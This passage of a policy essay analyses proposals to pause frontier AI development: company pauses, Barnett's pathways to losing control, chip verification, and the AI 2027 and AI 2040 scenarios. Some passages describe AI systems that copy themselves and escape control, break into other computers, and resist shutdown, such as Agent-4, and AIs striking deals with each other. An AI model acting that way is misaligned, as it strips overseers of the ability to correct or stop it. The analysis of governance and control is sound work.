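In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed it, but Amodei and Sam Altman did not. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. No government did. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter neglected the harm AI was already doing. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

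Amodei now says that the models of 2023 weren't capable enough to justify a pause. He may be right about those models, but the six months could also have been used to agree on what should trigger a later pause.

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for not stopping alone. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay uses up between about a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China, but it could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival. For short pauses, then, the more immediate threat comes from other American companies, which Congress could stop at the same time.

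The pressure from lost revenue depends on what is paused. Withdrawing Fable 5 cut off paying customers at once, whereas delaying the training of a future model does not. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, cites CNBC as saying that Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading proves little, but it suggests that a company can postpone training without immediately frightening its investors. The company would lose revenue later if a competitor's next model were better.

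A vague condition for restarting makes a pause easier to end when its disadvantages grow. "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied," Amodei wrote about January, according to IANS. Anthropic itself will judge whether it is satisfied, while its rivals are training. A published list of required results would at least let outsiders see whether the company had lowered its standard.

Companies can also change their promises before they come due. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had described an earlier change. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define detailed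 warning signs for the next level of danger, but it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having done so. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that policy.

Anthropic delayed its next training run nine months after dropping the commitment, so neither the written promise nor its removal was a good guide to what the company would do. The new condition is still worrying, because a company with little lead is under the most pressure to ignore a warning.

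### The argument that pauses backfire

Some critics think a pause would make AI development more dangerous, partly because chips accumulate while training stops. Suppose the compute available for a training run quadruples every year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024. A company that stops training for six months can restart with twice as much compute, and its next model may be a larger jump than anyone has had to deal with. After a six-week pause, the increase is only about 17 per cent.

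The company wouldn't recover all the lost progress, however. If algorithms account for about half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* estimates, a halt to all research would lose that half even if chips kept arriving. A halt that spares smaller experiments, like Anthropic's, would lose less, so the jump in progress when it ended would be larger. A regulator could reduce the jump by limiting the size of the first training run after the pause, though companies would object to a pause that didn't fully end.

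The other main argument is that the cautious fall behind and lose their influence to people who care less about safety. Amodei hopes to persuade competitors by example, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Thezvi answers that the American lead is large enough to manage this risk, and that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. This second point is persuasive for a delay of weeks, but a company that stopped for two years might no longer be able to set an example.

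AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on distilling or stealing those models, and it weakens as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

The Fable 5 order suggests that a pause could also backfire for reasons that have less to do with the race. If officials halt a model over a fault that weaker models share, companies and voters may take the next order less seriously, even if the evidence for it is better. Amodei's proposal for a regulator with clear procedures would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the response in the first hours of a real emergency unless the regulator could act before finishing its review.

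### From a company's halt to a state's

The pauses that clearly ended were easy to reverse. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government allowed it, and OpenAI restarted its largest run. Nobody had destroyed the weights or dismissed the researchers. This offers some reassurance to officials who fear that a pause would permanently give up American AI, at least for pauses of a few weeks. Nobody has tried to restart after a year, when staff might have left and a competitor might have moved ahead.

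The companies also chose most of the circumstances of their pauses. Anthropic delayed its training less than two weeks after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, with new models already on the market, and it can resume when it likes. A government might have to order a pause when a company is short of money or a rival has just caught up. The order would have to survive lawsuits, and the company might try to evade it. Voluntary pauses can't show how a company behaves when it disagrees with pausing. Anthropic complied quickly in June, but it expected to get its model back.

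Unlike any company, a government could also stop all the American developers together, so none of them would lose customers to the others by obeying. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, and a binding order could remove that uncertainty for the companies it covered. The order would not stop developers in China or any copies of the models that had already escaped the companies' control.

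## What may already be fixed when the decision comes

Escaped copies of a model are only one reason why an order to halt AI could come too late. Barnett, who works at MIRI, has tried to list the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and to judge which are reversible. His list concerns the whole world rather than one company, but it also helps identify what was already settled when the committee met in *AI 2027*.

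### What counts as keeping the option

By Barnett's definition, governments keep the option to restrain AI if they would "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" once they believed that further development posed unacceptable risks. They don't have to want a pause now, so a government can lose the option without noticing while it doesn't want to use it.

Which restrictions are enough depends on the plan, and his relies on limiting training. Governments would cap the compute for any training run and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research into training powerful models with less compute. Rival countries would check that the others complied.

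The plan is meant to keep anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the phrase for any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help people build a model that could, or could be modified to do either. A system that is very good at AI research would qualify even if it couldn't hurt anybody directly.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett describes 15 pathways to losing the option. He rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

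| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Ways round the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | – |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one or losing it to thieves; releasing one that can survive without people | – | – |
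| Political feasibility | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international checks; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The spread of chips is one of the difficult cases. Most AI computing power now sits in a few large data centres, so governments could probably find it. As chips spread, the number inspectors miss matters more than the share they find. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 98 per cent of them, the missing 200,000 could still train two frontier models at once, using Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips per model. Smuggled chips leave few records, and a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile. The rating isn't worse because inspectors could find some hidden chips later if governments cooperated. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Barnett says widespread proliferation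 might be effectively irreversible.

Better algorithms are harder to undo, because people can't be made to forget them. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms divide the compute it needs by r every year. After t years, a training run of the same length needs 100,000/rᵗ chips. Barnett collects estimates of r that range from 3 to 60. If r is 3, a cluster of 100 chips becomes enough after a little over six years. If r is 60, it takes about 20 months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on compute and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, such limits would probably stop working altogether. The estimates are too far apart to give much idea of when this would happen.

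Leaders who refuse international checks can later change their minds. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other deeply but accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. Failures of monitoring are also reversible. If countries stopped trusting the methods for distinguishing permitted work from forbidden training, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from the other side confirm it, but they would lose every useful service those chips had been running.

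However, the pathways affect each other. Barnett marks eight of the other pathways, including failed monitoring and refused checks, as ones that could directly cause somebody to train a dangerous model. A "reversible" problem that governments could fix this year may therefore lead to one they can never fix, if somebody takes advantage of it first.

### Why a trained model matters so much

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Inspectors can look for a small number of enormous clusters until someone trains a dangerous model, but after that they have to worry about every small cluster too.

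The model is also easy to copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread the work over many machines and save the model regularly. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Inspectors from a rival country would have to establish that no copy existed anywhere, including copies made before they arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

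Developers might instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, which researchers call unlearning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another paper from MIRI, judges current techniques insufficient. It estimates that better ones might take one to five years but adds that the approach may never work for advanced systems. Even perfect unlearning would change only the copies the developer still had.

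The most extreme case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on possible responses, which include disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet. He thinks even these might fail.

The danger from a stolen or hidden copy of a model depends on what it's used for. Running one copy may be enough to get instructions for a weapon, but automating AI research takes thousands of copies, and so a great deal of compute. A thief with a few dozen chips couldn't match the speed of the many copies of Agent-4 that OpenBrain runs in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the thief is a government with a huge data centre, and it still doesn't have enough chips.

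### The opening of *AI 2027*, sorted

Barnett doesn't apply his ratings to the scenario, and some of its events only roughly match his pathways. But by his definition, OpenBrain probably has a catastrophically dangerous model, Agent-2, by January 2027. Agent-2 can triple the company's algorithmic progress, and the safety team finds that it might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. This is nine months before the committee votes, and nobody in the story treats it as a point of no return.

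The government has a chance to act before the theft. In February a staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from doing little to full nationalisation. His advisers, who are technology industry leaders, warn against nationalising a successful company, and he only adds security requirements to its contract with the Pentagon. Chinese spies steal the weights before the changes help.

After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections to the outside. According to the scenario's notes, this fix is fairly quick and hardly slows research, and a similar theft of Agent-3 would then take more than three months. Agent-2 is roughly a third the size of Agent-3, so the same measure might have extended its theft from under two hours to about a month, long enough for somebody to stop it.

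The table sorts the main events of the opening by what the committee could still do about them in October.

| Earlier event | Could anyone undo it by October? | What the committee could still do |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | No | Make further thefts harder |
| OpenBrain trains Agent-4 | No, since nobody could prove that every copy was gone | Stop using it |
| OpenBrain finds ways for models to reason in a form people can't read | No, the knowledge remains | Build a system without them |
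| OpenBrain comes to rely on Agent-4 | Yes, at a high price | Return to Agent-3 and work more slowly |
| The government keeps allies in the dark | Partly | Brief them, though they have lost months of testing and some trust |
| The lead shrinks to two months | Yes | Give it up, or widen it with more compute |

An irreversible event can still leave most later choices open. The theft of Agent-2 is permanent, for example, but it doesn't decide the race. By August, DeepCent has Agent-2 working and has trained it further, but a chip shortage still holds the company back. DeepCent has also lost its last spy, so it has to train its own models from then on.

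Reliance on Agent-4 was hard to reverse, but OpenBrain had kept older models. It could restart Agent-3, and it built Safer-1 on the early training of Agent-2. Because models are easy to copy, a dangerous one is hard to eliminate, but it is also easier to go back to a safer one. In the race ending, going back soon becomes much harder. By December almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day, and within months senior officials would feel its loss as a personal bereavement as well as a practical disaster.

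Britain's exclusion began with how an agreement defined deployment. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement counted only release outside the company. OpenBrain used its best systems internally, so the British government never saw them. The US government could brief the British government in an afternoon, but British experts have lost the chance to test Agent-2 in January.

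OpenBrain's lead is the least fixed of these, since the company loses it and regains it in the slowdown ending. The politics also change. In July, the trailing American companies ask for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because the President already supports OpenBrain. Three months later, the leak has made a slowdown possible again.

The irreversible events in the opening had put a dangerous model beyond the government's reach, but the committee could still halt Agent-4. Barnett assesses the option of restraining AI everywhere, which is different from halting one system. A committee that confused the two might have given up on halting Agent-4 without good reason.

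### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that many technologies are easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what harm they will do. By the time people know about the harm, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", in his words as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). One reason, according to the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in the technology have formed around it by then.

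Collingridge used leaded petrol as an example. General Motors began selling it in 1923, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it had had only a few months to investigate and thought slower harm might still appear. Sales then resumed. By the time researchers had shown that small amounts of lead harm children, the industry had designed refineries and engines around the additive, and the United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

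The pause came while control was still easy, but it failed because the study was too short to detect the kind of harm that mattered. People weren't entirely ignorant of the danger either, since several doctors had warned in 1925 that lead from exhaust would slowly poison the public. What looks like ignorance in hindsight may have been a disputed warning at the time, much like the memo about Agent-4.

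Waiting for better evidence can weaken the case for strong intervention, because the intervention may no longer work by the time the evidence arrives. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a fault in a widely used automated share-trading tool. Regulators might prevent the damage if they act on limited information, but if they wait until they understand the fault, it may be too late for any action to work.

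Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to favour technologies and decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions another answer, which is to predict as early as possible the different futures that a technology might bring, with and without regulation. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are one attempt at this. Officials can use them to decide what to watch for, but can't learn from them whether a particular system is dangerous.

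Barnett adds that governments might lose control of AI without any sign of it. Collingridge's officials at least find out that they are late, because both the harm and the expense of stopping it are plain. With AI, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until somebody trains it, and there is no reliable measure of whether a system could drive research towards a dangerous successor by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

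This is a reasonable response to an invisible threshold, but the argument doesn't establish how early is early enough, or that the threshold is still ahead. Somebody could have made the same argument in 2019, and could make it again in 2035 if nothing had gone wrong. Barnett's proposals are easier to defend than the general argument because they are fairly modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring tools, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. He says none of this amounts to a halt, so a government could do all of it and later decide to proceed. The value of this preparation depends partly on what officials expect to learn while they wait.

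### Restraint that can't be undone

Barnett rates how hard it would be to recover the option of restraint, but not how hard it would be to end restraint once it was in place, which could matter just as much.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at some moment if people had good reason to be unsure of its long-run form before then, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, accepts this definition and points out that it leaves no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence. The definition also covers cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly won't, so it is looser than one requiring that nobody can.

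Finnveden and his co-authors think AGI could make institutions last indefinitely. As MacAskill summarises the argument, a dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing some constitution and let it control the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in several places and occasionally reload the original to check whether newer versions had drifted from their purpose. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

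A regime wouldn't need such power at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As a rough illustration, a government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power every decade has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century, and practically none of surviving a thousand years. If the risk is instead 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent over the next 20 years, 2.5 per cent over the next 40 and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent.

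MacAskill isn't arguing against a pause, but he expects leaders in a period of very fast technological change to want tools such as widespread surveillance, partly for the good reason that they would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The restraint Barnett describes could supply some of these tools. If better algorithms keep appearing, governments have to watch smaller computing clusters, and Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic and regularly interviewing researchers about their work. A regime that begins by monitoring a few hundred data centres could end up monitoring many people.

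Restraint could also concentrate power. Whoever decides which training runs may go ahead can offer permission to every company and ally, and would have little reason to give up that power. The merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a similar effect, although the committee in charge goes on to build superintelligence.

A pause would also cause some people to miss the benefits of more advanced AI. If that AI would have helped to cure a disease, restarting development later would still bring the cure, but too late for those who had died in the meantime. For them, the delay is as irreversible as anything on Barnett's list. The number of such people is very uncertain, because under his plan everyone could keep using existing systems, and nobody knows how much more a stronger one would add.

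Early restraint is probably less likely to become permanent than this suggests. The strongest mechanisms in MacAskill's essay, such as an AGI that enforces a constitution, need the technology that a halt would prevent. Leaders who imposed restraint after they had AGI would be much harder to remove than leaders who imposed it before. The history of arms control also suggests that restraint is fragile. Inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

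However, ordinary rules can last a long time without help from AGI. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban outlasted Concorde before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. A ban on large training runs might likewise last long after safety methods had improved, because an official who lifted it would take the blame if something went wrong. An expiry date would help, since supporters would have to make the case for restraint again, but it would also give a rival a date to prepare for.

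### Which pathways are moving

Evidence suggests that change is already under way on several of the pathways. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Two months later, Reuters reported that the US government had approved sales of one advanced chip to ten Chinese firms. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but Barnett notes that the absolute number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

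Large companies and small groups are also making progress on spreading a training run over many sites. This year one small group trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, using the machines of volunteers who didn't have to trust each other. Its weights would take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly a seventh of the size of the leading open models, so the method hasn't yet produced anything near the frontier. Algorithmic progress continues, and companies openly say they want to automate AI research.

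Other pathways are mostly speculation so far. A way to make chips without today's huge factories would make any plan to track chips unworkable, but Barnett considers this unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Nobody can say when a radically more efficient kind of AI might arrive, if it ever does. A war between the United States and China would end most hope of an agreement, but it is a possibility rather than a current trend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed one skill models would need to survive without people, getting into other people's computers, but that falls well short of lasting independence.

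The most important pathway, training a dangerous model, is the hardest to place in time. Barnett treats existing systems as safe enough to leave in use. But his definition includes any model that can "substantially aid" in building a dangerous one, and companies already use their models for a good deal of AI research. Readers applying the definition in good faith could disagree about whether this aid is substantial, and so about whether the pathway is still ahead of us or partly behind us.

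*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that governments have limited time to use the concentration of chip manufacturing. It also describes the technical means of monitoring chips as feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice, so governments don't yet have all the tools that a verified halt would need. Chips will get harder to find over time, but monitoring could improve. The best moment for a halt might therefore come later than today if governments worked on the tools and kept the chips from spreading. If they did neither, waiting would only make a halt harder.

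The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett attaches no probabilities to them. He and his institute also favour a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which he wrote with three others, proposes one and argues that it must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. People who want a halt have a motive to believe that time is short. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and the claims about copying and algorithms don't depend on anyone's opinion of a pause. The political ratings are more open to dispute because they rest on guesses about how leaders and voters would behave. It would be useful to have people who oppose a halt rate the same 15 pathways and, by the same standard, the ways restraint could become permanent.

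## Scenarios that place the choice earlier, later or elsewhere

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes while Agent-4 is at work but people can still switch it off. The writers picked that moment, and their group has since published two stories that put the decision elsewhere. In one, governments act before anybody has built a system like Agent-4. In the other, Agent-4 resists when OpenBrain shuts it down. All three stories assume that progress will be fast and very dangerous, but they differ on whether officials still have a real choice.

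### A deal before the dangerous system exists

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the recommended path it had promised after *AI 2027*. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China make a deal, which the group calls Plan A, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead.

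*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the decision in 2029. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new administration adopts a plan the following year. The infrastructure for the full plan is ready in 2030. The decision comes two years later than the vote in *AI 2027*, but at an earlier stage of AI development, because AI develops more slowly in this story.

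The President couldn't safely wait much longer. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, which quotes the scenario at length, the scenario's writers expect only two months between AI that outperforms the top human experts and superintelligence if the race continues. A President who waited for AI to outperform those experts before calling Beijing would have about two months to negotiate.

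Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, describes the politics in *Introducing Plan A*. After a series of alarming models, the US government concludes that it can't control events while the race goes on. The President proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Chinese leaders have similar fears about AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie is better for them than the likely result of a race.

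The writers assumed that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as they think it really would and cheats when it would benefit. The scenario is therefore evidence about what a wise government might achieve, but not about how likely any government is to act that way.

This is a large assumption because of the American lead. China has the most reason to sign a deal while it is behind, but the United States then has the least reason to offer one. In *AI 2027*, the President turns down a Chinese proposal because America is winning. The writers also expect the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly, and in *additional research for plan a* they say they are especially unsure about American domestic governance, which is outside their expertise. A reader of the announcement doubted that the companies would stay private, arguing that a government frightened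 enough to make this deal would probably take them over.

### From a stopgap to a lasting system

The deal starts with a worldwide pause on new training runs while diplomats negotiate the rest. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and companies can keep running the models they already have. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* calls this first version a "crude stopgap deal" that governments can make sturdier.

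The two governments then take joint control of the chips. Alexander thinks this is easy for new chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Older chips are harder to find, but most are in very large data centres, and inspectors should be able to trace many of the others through the manufacturers' sales records. The writers estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would then move to licensed sites that the other side can inspect.

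After that, training resumes under a ceiling on model capability, which rises at the same rate in both countries. Companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, a rule called total research transparency. They keep the weights secret, since a covert project or a terrorist group could run a stolen or published copy. Any company with enough chips can reach the ceiling, so nobody gets far ahead.

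In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling once AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts. They use these AIs for several years to work on alignment, without fully trusting them. The AIs run in sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the newest systems have the right goals, governments give them some final powers, such as the ability to block a nuclear launch ordered without good reason.

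The 2029 decision is therefore only the first of several. Officials decide again about each new kind of training, when to hold the ceiling, and the handover. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A committee that made a mistake in 2031 could often correct it in 2032, which the committee in *AI 2027* can't count on. Even this slower world would change very quickly by ordinary standards. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions an economy that might double every year.

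### How each side would check the other

Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running a finished one. The traffic between chips differs, because during training thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas small groups can run a finished model largely on their own. If engineers limit the connections between the groups, the data centre can still serve its customers but becomes very bad at training.

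*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated the two kinds of work. Another method uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic to check what the chips are doing. Engineers had built prototypes of both by 2026. Plan A calls for every chip to eventually carry software that lets either government halt it at any time, and would use a cruder switch until then.

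Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives some independent support for this. It concludes that checking compliance with rules on data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could run checks without learning each other's secrets. The report finds verification much less promising for mobile devices, such as weapons that use AI.

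Some of the engineering is still far from ready. In an initial test by the firm Amodo Design, provably wiping a rack of machines took about 24 hours and reportedly left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hold about a hundred copies of a leading open model. One suggested remedy is to keep storage drives out of the racks.

The writers accept that slow progress on verification would make Plan A riskier, more expensive and more frantic. A government could do much of the engineering needed for verification before deciding whether to sign a deal. If it waited until 2029, it might want a deal but have no way to verify it.

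### Cheating and collapse

Plan A assumes that China, and perhaps the United States, will hide whatever it can. By Barnett's figures, even the missing 1.5 per cent of chips could be enough to train a model like today's frontier models. The plan can't rule out a covert project, so it relies on such a project being slow.

The writers calculate that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, compared with about a year for an open race. The difference is mainly due to a shortage of chips. With 1.5 per cent of a country's compute, a project would need about 67 years to do the calculations that all of it could do in one. Better algorithms would shorten this considerably, so the estimate depends on how many of them reach the covert project.

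For this reason the governments try to get most progress from more compute and to slow work on algorithms. This choice makes sense because people can later destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget an idea. However, total research transparency works against it, because a covert project can read whatever the companies publish. The writers hope that companies will do less research on algorithms if they can't keep the results to themselves.

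To make the extra compute reversible, China and America each build their new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to stop America from getting them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The scenario's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

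This is the weakest part of the plan. Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticised it, calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". If the deal failed and the data centres survived, both countries would race with far more compute than they had in 2029. Larsen accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if faster progress brings large benefits, verification works and the destruction is reliable. The opposite policy, keeping chips scarce while research on algorithms continues, would leave less compute for a race but allow more progress that nobody could undo. A commenter who favoured this policy thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

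Deterrence also needs a clear signal. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to safety. If China's economy depended less on the chips than America's did, wrecking both countries' data centres could leave China relatively stronger.

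The writers worry most about a harmful AI design getting through all the safeguards. Better chip tracking wouldn't prevent this. Regulators would have to recognise a bad safety case and reject it, perhaps while companies and voters were enjoying the fastest growth in history. *AI 2040* moves the first decision to a better moment, but it still relies on officials to judge well many times afterwards.

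### Plan S, a full halt

The scenario also describes Plan S, which shuts down frontier development entirely. The AI Futures Project team is sympathetic to it, and said in the discussion under the announcement that the plan "might even be better than Plan A".

They don't recommend a halt, mainly because they expect any treaty to fail eventually. They think even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The START treaties lasted about thirty years, but the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three. If a halt ended in a crisis, the race would resume under worse conditions, and alignment research would have had no help from stronger AIs.

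How much this matters depends on the yearly risk that the treaty collapses. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the figures are 90 and 74 per cent. A plan that needs thirty years would probably fail at the higher risk, but at the lower risk the extra time may be worth more than help from AIs that people can't fully trust.

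Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that AI help with alignment would be worth much. In a reaction that thezvi quotes, he argues that people working with AIs would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The checks that Plan A requires would make the switch easier, since both governments would already know where the chips are.

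The two plans also begin similarly. In the versions of Plan S the writers prefer, governments stop making frontier AI more capable, think for several years and then resume. A President in 2029 could therefore agree to halt training without choosing between the two plans. She would have to choose later, when she knew more about whether the treaty was holding.

Other readers suggested going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. One of the writers thought this might be as good as Plan A but worried about covert projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage while data centres were common, but could be decisive if the world had given them up.

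### Who settles disputes, and who reads the conversations

*Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining how to see and destroy compute but hardly explaining how the two countries would decide what to forbid. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators think this is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The President calls Xi Jinping, and after threatening and yelling at each other, they agree to a ban.

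The critic doubts that governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without better rules for disputes. One of the writers replied that even this arrangement improves on the present one, and invited people to propose a better procedure. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a goal, but weaker support for the claim that the two countries would sign, because each would want to know in advance how it could lose a dispute.

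The critic also doubts that China would feel it needs such a deal. The United States may be about eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The writer concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to.

The strongest complaints are about privacy. According to the critic, the plan allows computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide to serve consumers without recording what they write. Computing power equal to another 100 million chips could run with only a chance of keeping a record, and up to 100 billion would offer no such protection. At those limits, the fully private part would be a millionth the size of the unprotected part. If people use AI to run businesses and political campaigns, a government with access to the rest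 could learn almost anything.

Alexander answers part of this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the chip rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections but most people notice nothing. He cites the plan's estimate that a country would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, so laptops would not need licences. He also notes that the Trump administration introduced controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, and that nobody called them tyranny.

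The comparison works for the factories and the buyers, but not for the worry about what passes through the chips, because a pharmacy inspector can't read the customers' letters. Alexander also concedes that a ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, and that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the rest. The writer who answered the critic said the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, the writers could change those parts, but the two governments wouldn't have to do the same.

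Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, raised a more general problem, which he called "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events the writers expect and which they only hope for. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* had the same problem, but it is greater here because the hopeful part lasts more than ten years.

### A shutdown order that Agent-4 resists

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the group's story from early 2026, goes in the opposite direction and changes two premises of *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each a month behind, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down.

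The second change, Agent-4's resistance to being switched off, accounts for most of the difference in outcome. Suppose OpenBrain had the same competitors but Agent-4 stayed off when people switched it off. The company would lose its lead within a month or so, and officials would need to restrain three American developers instead of one, but their orders would still have an effect. If Agent-4 resisted and OpenBrain had no American competitors, the vote to slow down could still fail.

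The competitors affect what people can do next. A committee with a contract at one company can't stop several advanced systems, and whoever tries to contain Agent-4 may have to rely on an AI that is just as hard to trust. A rival system might oppose Agent-4 for its own reasons, but it could also make a deal with it, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. People would still make decisions, but these would increasingly be about which AI to side with.

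The committee's order to shut down Agent-4 comes too late here because of earlier decisions that nobody treated as a point of no return. OpenBrain had given Agent-4 control of its cybersecurity and much of its daily business, so the company depended on the system for protection when it needed to shut it down. If OpenBrain had kept those jobs for weaker systems or for people, the same order at the same time would have had a better chance of working. But the company might also have lost ground to competitors only a month behind, which helps to explain why it would take the risk.

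### A choice among regimes

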